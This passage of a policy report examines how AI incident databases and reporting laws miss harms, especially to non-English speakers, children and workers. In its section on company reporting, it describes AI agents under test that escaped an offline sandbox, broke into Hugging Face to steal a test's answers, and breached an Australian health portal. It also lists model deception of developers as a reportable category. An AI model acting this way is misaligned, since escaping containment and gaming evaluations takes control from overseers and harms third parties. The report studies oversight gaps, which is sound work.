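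Companies could provide information the press misses, but they rarely do. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have recorded official responses from the organizations that built or used the AI system involved. Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. Some laws now require companies to report certain incidents, but those laws are narrow and most of the reports are not public.

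### Harms that nobody traces to AI

Attribution is a bigger obstacle here than in the other systems. A patient with a rash knows which pill they took, and a robbery victim knows they were robbed. But someone who is refused a loan, a job or a benefit may not know that software made or influenced the decision. In the terms used by Felstiner et al., this person can name the injury but cannot blame the right cause, and may blame the bank clerk or themselves instead.

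The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public only after it had done serious harm. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Families fell into severe financial difficulty, the authorities took many children into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is still unclear when officials began using the faulty parts of the algorithm. The database's editors recorded the whole scandal as one incident, although they could have recorded the harm to each family separately.

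The mix of incidents in AIAAIC fits this explanation. In May 2024, media, entertainment, sports and the arts accounted for 21% of its incidents and cars for 10%, while banking and financial services accounted for 4%. Unlike a deepfake or a crash, a credit model is not visible to the public. Banks may also cause less harm with AI than film studios and carmakers, and the counts alone cannot rule that out.

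To show that AI caused a loan refusal, someone has to show both that AI was involved and that the person would have received the loan without it. Paeth and colleagues, most of whom have edited the AIID or its classifications, think that this is sometimes impossible to know, and that some facts would remain unavailable even if the law required companies to report. The AIID's definition of an incident partly avoids the problem by requiring only an alleged harm. This makes reporting easier for people who suspect AI, but it doesn't help people who have no reason to suspect it.

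### What the counts miss about chatbots and self-harm

One AI product can fail thousands of people in the same way, and the databases may hold one entry for all of them or none. Mengesha and colleagues compared the relevant entries with an estimate of how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support.

The researchers found 2 matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people. Three others described safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

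The researchers estimated the true number mainly from OpenAI's figures. The company reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it published how often its models responded badly in difficult cases. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots.

| US conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users sought support over self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
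| The chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

Most of these conversations presumably did not end in an injury, so nobody would expect the databases to contain four million entries. But the trends also differ. The estimated total number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the estimated risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The number of cases in the databases tripled, so someone who read only the databases might conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

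The estimates are rough, and the researchers rated their confidence as medium. The true numbers are higher if other companies' chatbots respond worse than OpenAI's, as character-based chatbots popular with teenagers may well do. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

Public attention also changes the counts over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, argues that interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, a flat or falling count could hide growing harm.

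### Which countries the entries come from

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database (AIID) between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, scams or fraud. Iradukunda suggests these harms dominate because they are easier to discover than harms inside institutions.

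Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population, but its share of AI use would be a fairer comparison and is probably much lower. Iradukunda does not give that share. If it were 5%, the AIID's 4.2% would be nearly proportionate, and the OECD's 1.3% would be about a quarter of the expected share. Use is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a deepfake can harm someone who has never used AI, and most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied harmed people other than the user.

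Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's incidents were linked to the United States, 6.5% to the United Kingdom and 5.9% to China. Mengesha and colleagues put the US share of ChatGPT users at about 18%, so the US share of incidents is about 2.6 times as large. This comparison is rough because ChatGPT is only one product, and many of AIAAIC's incidents involve cars or other systems. AIAAIC also lists both the country where an incident originated and the one it mainly affected, so an American product that harms people elsewhere may count as American.

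India, with about as many people as Africa, accounted for 2.3% of AIAAIC's incidents. These figures suggest that the databases cover countries unevenly, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, concludes the same about companies. It finds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organizations because they rely on the media.

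In an article on the AIID's blog, Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, describes the African gap as structural and not a failure of the databases. Iradukunda, who thanks two of the database's staff for comments, argues that editors who depend on public reports cannot record harms that never become public, and that few people in Africa monitor harm from AI. This explanation is mostly persuasive, but the choice of sources also matters. The AIID's contributors look at African news sites and fact-checking services, and the African share of its entries is three times the OECD's. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, according to its notes on *Event Registry data*, so its average for the whole period combines two methods.

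### What machine translation can and cannot fix

Until August 2022 every report in the AIID was in English. The editors then began accepting reports in 133 languages and using machine translation to display them, as McGregor and Varela (2022) explain in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*. The site itself was at first available only in English and Spanish, because the editors did not trust the weakest translations and had collaborators who could correct errors in those two languages. As a warning, McGregor and Varela cite a translation app that turned the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister into an obscenity. The editors label translated text, link to the original and let readers report mistakes.

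Translation helps with capture, the fifth filter. A Swahili news story can now enter the database, and an engineer in California can read it. But someone still has to notice the harm, connect it to AI and publish a story, and someone else has to submit it. Nearly two years after the change, the AIID's main sources were still the eight British and American outlets. Some contributors now use Google Translate and language models to search foreign news, which adds more than waiting for submissions.

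Machine translation is weakest for languages with little digital text, and reports in those languages are probably the scarcest. A translation error could hide a case from a search or make an editor misjudge whether AI was involved.

### Children and workers

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Every incident came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator, a company or another third party, and none included a child's own account. A child may also have no way to complain to the company behind an AI tool. In Almendralejo, Spain, fake nude images of girls at one school circulated among their classmates in 2023. The girls had never used the app that made the images, so they had no user account and had not agreed to its terms.

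About a third of the incidents involved sexualized images or sexual exploitation. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most, because adults are more likely to notice and report these cases than a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. The researchers did not record countries and relied mainly on English-language sources, so the data cannot show which children are missing.

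Harm to workers can be hard to find even when a database has recorded it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for such harm in the AIID's 721 incidents from August 2024. The AIID had no field for workers, so Ledford searched for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and identified 57 relevant incidents, or 8%. The search could not find cases in which no news story used any of the search words.

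The OECD monitor does label incidents involving workers, and Ledford found 600 US incidents with that label from January 2023 to August 2024. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. About 35% described future threats instead of actual harm, compared with 25% of incidents in the whole database. The label covers engineers under pressure to build AI as well as people whose jobs AI changes or replaces. Ledford concluded that neither database gives policymakers a reliable picture of harm to workers. Without an independent record, such as workplace injury logs, Ledford could not estimate how many harms were missing.

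### Harms that build up slowly

Both the AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, as Li and colleagues point out, but many harms have no such event. For example, people may gradually lose the habit of thinking through a problem themselves, or an illustrator may get a little less work each month. Paeth and colleagues say that the AIID's editors do include some broader harms, such as YouTube recommending false claims of election fraud mainly to people who already doubted the result. They find these broader harms the hardest to analyze, because it may be impossible to identify one person whom the recommendations harmed.

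Slow harms are often noticed only when they end in a sudden event. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a chatbot character before dying by suicide in 2024. Journalists and the databases recorded the death, but another child could go through the same months of dependence, survive, and never be recorded. Among the 1,331 incidents, the researchers classified 79 as addiction or compulsive use and none as desensitization, in which a child becomes used to disturbing material.

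These omissions can change conclusions about who is harmed. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but they acknowledge that slow harms such as dependence and isolation may fall largely on users. If the databases included those harms, users' share of the total could be larger.

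### Worse answers and fewer reports

Low reporting would matter more if AI also worked less well for the people who seldom report. Like Group B in the phone company example, they could then suffer more harm and still have fewer entries. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. Iradukunda cites research in which models were more likely to give harmful advice in such languages, for example on building bombs or committing fraud. Those experiments tested whether safeguards would stop dangerous requests, so they provide less evidence about whether ordinary users get worse answers to medical or legal questions.

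The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, put 1,704 questions about 213 countries to Llama-3 8B, a small and now old model, and found that its knowledge of lower-income countries was weaker. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) starts from the expectation that models asked about such countries will invent figures, answer vaguely or refuse. Neither paper covers the effect of the language of the question, and current models may do much better than Llama-3 8B.

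The AI Incident Database (AIID) records some AI errors in less common languages, but they tend to involve prominent people. One entry is an offensive translation that Facebook produced for a ceremony marking the king of Thailand's birthday. If an ordinary Thai family's message were mistranslated as an insult, the error would have little chance of making the news.

### Estimating a total from two lists

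Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose one list has 500 incidents, another has 400, and 200 appear on both. The second list therefore caught 200 of the first list's 500, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all incidents, its 400 entries must be 40% of the total, which is 1,000. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

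where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Here N = 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 700 different incidents, so about 300 are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, and that every incident has some chance of being on each. Lists that draw on the same press violate both assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AIID and the OECD monitor probably overlap substantially. In the next example, the true total is 2,000 incidents, of which half never appear in the English-language press and 200 of the others are famous.

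| | Famous | Less known | Not in English-language press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| First list | 180 | 320 | 0 | 500 |
| Second list | 180 | 220 | 0 | 400 |
| On both lists | 162 | 88 | 0 | 250 |

The lists still contain 500 and 400 incidents, but they now share 250 instead of 200 because both include most of the famous ones. The estimate falls to 500 × 400 / 250 = 800, although the true total is 2,000. An analyst could correct part of the error by applying the formula separately to famous and less-known incidents, which gives 200 and 800, or 1,000 in total. The other 1,000 incidents are on neither list and cannot affect the calculation. To find them, the analyst would need a list from a different kind of source, such as a legal aid office or a helpline.

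Poor matching pushes the estimate the other way. If the analyst in the first example failed to match 50 of the 200 shared incidents, perhaps because the lists gave them different titles or dates, the estimate would rise to 500 × 400 / 150, or about 1,330. The OECD monitor's duplicate entries would also raise it by making one list look longer. An estimate from the real databases would contain errors in both directions, so it could be close to the true total only by luck.

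## Who can report harm from AI to companies and governments

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on journalists, so they miss harms that never make the news. Some governments now require AI companies to report incidents directly, and a few also take reports from the public. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, South Korea and California had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can do many tasks). New York and Illinois have since added their own laws.

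| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and some large incidents | August 2, 2026, but most high-risk rules start later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
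| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| China, generative AI rules | Companies offering AI services to the public | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | August 2023 |

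### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 applies to providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Harm from these systems rarely reaches the news databases, so the duty to report could fill a gap.

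Under the Act, a serious incident is one that results in a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. Discrimination in hiring or lending could count as a breach of rights.

*Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the provider 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of consumer protection law. The provider reports to the national regulator in the country where the incident occurred, and must then investigate and correct the problem. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the regulator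 also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to interview the person harmed or tell them that a report exists.

The Article 73 duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but it covers almost nothing yet because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amendments that postponed them to July 27, 2026. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves these rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It does not change Article 73's start date, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendments did not postpone apply from August 2026.

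Older systems may remain exempt from the duty for longer. The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring tool sold in 2027 without the tool's provider having to report an incident.

Providers also still lacked final guidance on reporting in mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission was supposed to issue it by August 2, 2025, but opened a consultation on a draft only on September 26, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The guidance could determine how serious a breach of rights must be before a provider has to report it.

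Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to stay quiet.

The 2026 amendments also send some reports about high-risk systems to the AI Office, mainly when the same company built both the model and the system that uses it. The AI Office must forward the information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For example, if the AI Office receives a report about a Portuguese job applicant harmed by software from a company represented in Ireland, it must forward the information to the Irish regulator.

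Members of the public can instead use Article 85, which lets any person or organization complain to a national regulator if they think someone has broken the Act. A community group can therefore complain on someone else's behalf. But the complainant has to know that AI was involved and have grounds to believe that its use was illegal, which is much harder than knowing that a bank turned them down. The AI Office may act on these complaints but does not have to. Under the amendments, it must respond within four months when a national regulator asks it to look into a case, but it has no deadline for responding to a member of the public.

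EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches they learned about through their work, so it does not cover ordinary bank customers or chatbot users. Article 85 of the EU AI Act, which covers complaints to regulators, does not specify which languages regulators must accept. The Commission publishes its overview of the Act in the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic, Turkish or Ukrainian, although many people living in the EU speak them.

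### What the American thresholds leave out

California's SB 53 covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest projects reach. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents in the same way. There are four kinds:

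- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

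Many small harms to one group would not be reportable under SB 53. If a chatbot misinformed speakers of one language about a benefit and 200,000 of them lost $500 each, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the threshold, and nobody would be injured. Even with 20 times as many victims, the error would not be reportable, because the law covers only damage from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading human control.

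SB 53 is unusual in also requiring the Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public. Wei and Heim describe this as a hotline. The public can use it only for critical safety incidents, and a report has to explain why the event qualifies. Few users could tell whether a model had deceived its developer. The law sets no requirements for languages other than English. It prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it has no similar protection for users.

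The office must keep the reports out of public records and publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. A regulator could therefore receive every required report and still not know which groups were harmed.

Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers have chosen the wrong threshold for mandatory reporting, because an incident that kills 50 people will be public knowledge anyway and a report adds little. They would require a report when the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, and would let regulators adjust the list of reportable events. This would bring in more reports of near misses and security failures. It would help people with small individual losses only if regulators treated an unequal pattern of errors as new information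 about risk.

### User complaints under China's rules

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies must give people a way to report problems, and must themselves report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. People can complain about a single bad answer without showing that anyone was injured.

The government receives a narrower range of complaints than the company does. The company must pass on illegal content, which in China includes political speech that the authorities forbid. If wrong medical advice is harmful but legal, the complaint can stop at the company. Users may also hesitate to draw official attention to what they asked a chatbot. The rules could therefore produce many reports and still leave the government poorly informed about harm to users.

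### A company can report only what it notices

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned who was responsible five days later, when OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so its researchers had turned off some safeguards and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required a report, because nobody was injured and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available.

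Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable in the EU, where OpenAI told the AI Office about it, but that future incidents may not be. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding EU rules rely on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check them.

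By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. In one of them, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026). Ordinary Australians could hardly have noticed the breach, so they depended on OpenAI to detect and disclose it. Wei and Heim did not list Australia among the places with a reporting requirement.

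Legal reporting deadlines do little to speed up detection. The EU's 15-day deadline starts when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A lender's software supplier that never compares results by language may never learn that the software treats one group worse.

Companies often learn of harm from complaints, so the reports they are required to make can depend on people choosing to complain. In the invented example below, a company investigates a problem once it has received 25 complaints, then finds everyone affected and includes them in its report.

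| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share who complain to the company | 10% | 1% |
| Complaints | 50 | 10 |
| Does the company investigate? | Yes | No |
| Harms reported to the regulator | 500 | 0 |

If Group B's complaints had gone directly to the regulator, they would at least have shown that something was wrong. But they fall below the company's threshold, so a fivefold gap in complaints leaves the regulator with all of the other group's complaints and none of Group B's.

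The duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. The same could happen with monitoring, because a company that checks how its chatbot performs in 40 languages will find more to report than one that checks only English, and may look less safe as a result.

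### What users can do

The easiest way to report harm is through the feedback button or form inside the product. Wei and Heim found that not all developers offer users or the public a way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always seem to record what the harm was. From a click on a "bad response" button, the company can learn that someone disliked an answer, but not that they acted on it and fell ill.

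The button appears when the user reads the answer, but the damage may come weeks later. People also ask chatbots about subjects they do not understand, so they may not know that an answer was wrong. And a button inside the product cannot help people who never used it, such as the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them.

There is little public information on how many users complain to AI companies, or in which languages. The OpenAI figure behind Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimate describes the content of users' conversations, so it does not depend on anyone filing a complaint.

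Users in the United States can also complain to a consumer agency such as the FTC, but the evidence on fraud suggests that few will. Buyers of useless weight-loss products hardly ever complain to an authority. People who get bad advice from a chatbot are probably similar, since they have paid little or nothing and may blame themselves. The FTC's database does not record race or ethnicity, so even a large number of chatbot complaints would show little about which groups were missing.

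Lawsuits are the most visible way to report harm from AI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm.

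A private suit usually depends on finding a lawyer willing to take the case. Many American lawyers who represent injured people work for a share of the payout, often about a third. That comes to $1 million from a $3 million award for a death, but only $167 from a $500 loss, which would not pay for the first hour or two of work. Lawyers can combine small claims in a class action, but somebody first has to discover that many people suffered the same harm. After a death, the family also has to suspect that a chatbot played a part, perhaps because they found the conversations. If those are in a language that neither the lawyer nor the court can read, translation adds to the cost.

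When an attorney general sues, victims don't each have to hire a lawyer. But the state still has to learn of the harm, and it may rely on the same complaints and news stories that miss some groups. Unlike other channels, a lawsuit lets a court order a company to hand over internal records. Chat logs could then reveal victims who never complained, as the customer lists did in Raval's fraud study.

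### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies will otherwise keep embarrassing events to themselves. Dixon and Frase (2024) report in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in US health care had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, and that the government had moved towards mandatory reporting in cybersecurity. If companies must report by law, harmed people also do not need to know that a reporting system exists. But mandatory reporting captures only harms that the law defines and the company detects, so it is likely to overrepresent severe harms and customers who complain.

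The case for voluntary reporting is that people share more when they do not expect punishment. Voluntary systems can also collect near misses and unusual events that no legal definition anticipated. But records of fraud and drug side effects show that these systems tend to attract people who know about them and feel confident using them.

Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with "citizen reporting", which is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would follow a common minimum standard so that agencies could compare the data. Dixon and Frase also want an independent body to investigate major incidents, as in transport, and suggest exploring ways to collect technical data automatically.

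Wei and Heim likewise favor collecting reports from many kinds of people, because knowledge of AI incidents is scattered among users, companies and others. Their main example is pesticide harm, on which farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies contribute information.

The 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper cites one study's estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, compared with a reporting rate of about 6% for drug reactions. Most of the wildlife collision reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

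The comparison overstates the benefit of having many channels, because a bird strike is easier to recognize than a drug reaction, and certainly easier than a biased credit score. Extra channels also help only if different people use them. A website, an app and a hotline all in English would mostly collect more reports from the same groups.

### A regulator or an independent body

Regulators usually run the systems that take reports from the public. Wei and Heim cite evidence that these systems improve product safety, especially when the regulator can act on the reports. People have more reason to file a complaint if they believe it will lead to a fine or a recall. But regulators may avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad.

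People in an industry are often more willing to talk to a body that cannot punish them. Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for this. Pilots trust it with their mistakes because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it. One system can rarely serve both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies to account, because the threat of penalties drives away the people whose mistakes would be most useful to learn from. Governments may therefore need a separate system for each purpose.

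A reporting body that the industry trusts may not be trusted by the public. An immigrant who fears deportation may distrust any official body, whether or not it can fine an AI company. Having a private organization collect complaints may not solve this, since fraud victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas also complained less to the private Better Business Bureaus.

### Named or anonymous reports

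A named report lets an investigator ask the sender questions, check the facts and spot duplicates. An anonymous report protects people who could lose a job, a visa or a relationship by reporting. Wei and Heim distinguish both from confidential reporting, in which the organization receiving the report knows who sent it but keeps the name from others.

Allowing anonymous reports would probably lead more frightened people to report, but it can make it harder to tell who is still missing. If the form leaves out everything that might identify the reporter, including language and ethnicity, the data will have the same gaps that prevent the FDA from looking for signals in one group. Confidential reporting avoids this if people trust that their identity will be protected. They are more likely to trust this when the body receiving the report has no power over them and no duty to share names with the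 police or immigration officials.

Companies want some anonymity too. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them combine reports and remove identifying details so that they are not punished for finding problems, which could encourage them to look harder. But if a company combines 40 incidents into one total and leaves out the users' languages, nobody outside the company can see that 30 of them involved the same small group.

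## How AI incident reporting could find the people it misses

Companies and regulators that want to learn about harm to people who seldom complain can make complaining easier and look for the harm themselves. Complaining is easier with forms in more languages, help from people the victim already trusts, protection from immigration officials and notices about AI. Surveys, audits and usage figures can find harm that nobody reported, and can show whether these changes have reached the people who were missing.

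### Complaining in any language, inside the product

A chatbot can take a complaint in the conversation where the problem arose. The user describes the problem in any language, by speaking or typing. The chatbot asks a question or two, such as whether the user acted on its answer, and a language model translates the account for staff. The user doesn't have to find a website, write in English or call during office hours.

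Simpler forms bring in more reports but may not close the gaps between groups. The FTC's shorter fraud form did not close the racial gap in complaints, and the trial of the hospital reporting tool did not show whether its Spanish version helped Spanish speakers.

A simple tool can reveal differences in harm between language groups. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020–21 study in which the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect data from people who regretted watching certain YouTube videos. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. People who install a browser extension are probably more confident with technology than most, so the study may have missed others who fared worse.

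Translation adds errors of its own. McGregor and Varela tested machine translation between Spanish and English for the AI Incident Database in 2022. They found the results understandable but awkward and inconsistent, and did not publish error rates. Missing context can also cause errors. The Korean book title that an app turned into an obscenity literally means "that, that", and without the context of a serious book, the app used a slang meaning common on the internet. Short complaints can be ambiguous in the same way. In "It told me to stop taking it", the second "it" might be a medicine or a bus, and a person reading only the translation could guess wrong. Software that asks the person complaining what "it" means can prevent some of these mistakes.

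Today's models translate better than those of 2022, and even a translation system that ruined 30% of the reports in one language would be more useful than a form that people cannot fill in. Software that sorts the translated reports by severity would do more damage if it regularly marked serious ones as trivial. To catch this, bilingual reviewers could read a random sample of the original reports each month, including those the software had marked as trivial. Their pay would be the main cost, especially for languages with few speakers. The method also depends on users noticing that an answer was wrong, and people harmed by a product they don't use would need a separate public form.

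### Relatives, clinics and unions

Some people cannot report a harm because the harm stops them from recognizing it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 accounts of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, collected them through an online form. About half came from the people affected, and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. The share describing a loss of insight, meaning that the person did not realize they were unwell, was 38 percentage points higher among accounts from others than among first-hand accounts. All four accounts of suicide came from someone else.

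Morrin and colleagues point out that relatives and partners may also notice only the more severe or obvious cases. They seem to miss teenagers. Twelve of the 95 first-hand accounts came from people under 18, but only one of the 90 others concerned a minor. A system that relied on parents would have missed most of the young people in this sample. The accounts were also geographically narrow, with 69% from North America, three from Asia and one from Africa.

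Professionals and worker groups can also act as proxy reporters. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects doctors' comments on an AI "scribe", software that writes up appointments. If many doctors report the same kind of error, such as wrong medication times, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the supplier. FairFare pools pay data from drivers for ride-hailing companies. The combined figures helped drivers organize and influenced legislation, which one driver's suspicion of underpayment probably could not have done.

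Clinics, immigrant associations and legal aid offices could report harm from chatbots and automated decisions on behalf of the people they serve. A radio station that broadcasts in a minority language could pass on cases from its listeners without turning each one into a news story. A regulator would have to pay for the time and training, since many of these organizations are short of staff. Paying by the hour is safer than paying per report, which would reward people for blaming AI without checking. But proxy reporters hear only from people who come to them, so someone with no relatives nearby, no union and no clinic would still go uncounted.

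### Keeping reports away from police, immigration officials and employers

Hispanic victims reported crimes less often under Secure Communities, which suggests that people care about where their information could end up. A promise of confidentiality from a complaints office's staff is therefore weak if immigration officials can access the office's database.

A stronger approach is for a separate body to collect as little personal information as possible. It would not ask about immigration status and would store names apart from complaints, and the law would forbid it from sharing them with police, immigration officials or employers. Anonymous reporters could use a case number to answer follow-up questions. The evidence that this would increase reporting of harm from AI is indirect and comes mainly from a modest rise in Hispanic people's crime reports after immigrant-friendly reforms.

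The Human Line Project already separates names from complaints. It removed everything that could identify people before sending their accounts to Morrin and colleagues at King's College London. Without contact details, the researchers could not verify any diagnosis or ask for missing facts. A union collecting complaints about scheduling software could similarly give the employer only totals, and only when at least ten workers had complained.

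Separate staff and secure storage cost money, and keeping police from accessing reports usually takes legislation. Even then, the AI company may hold the original conversation, which a court could order it to hand over. People also have to believe the promise of confidentiality, and they are more likely to believe it from a community group they know than from a notice on a government website.

### Telling people that AI was involved

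Few people know about the uses of AI that could affect them most. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey conducted with the Alan Turing Institute, found that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan and 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. The researchers did not ask whether people had been subject to these systems, because respondents would probably find it hard to say. In a 47-country survey reported in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), about half of the people did not feel they understood AI or knew when organizations were using it.

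A lender could add two sentences to a refusal letter. One would say that software scored the application, and the other would give a telephone number where the applicant can ask for a person to review it, and list the languages available. This costs little because the letter goes out anyway, and it tells applicants that software was involved, which they might not otherwise know. Many people would welcome it. In the UK survey, 65% said that a way to appeal AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% wanted information on how AI had reached a decision about them.

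A notice telling applicants that software was involved does not tell them whether it was unfair. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite a study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behavior counted as harm when they did not know how it had treated other people. A notice may also increase complaints more among confident applicants than among others, which would widen the reporting gap. A lender could measure this by sending the notice to a random half of applicants for a few months. Both halves would face the same software, so any difference in complaints would come from the notice. The lender could then compare the notice's effect across language groups.

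### Surveys of harm from AI

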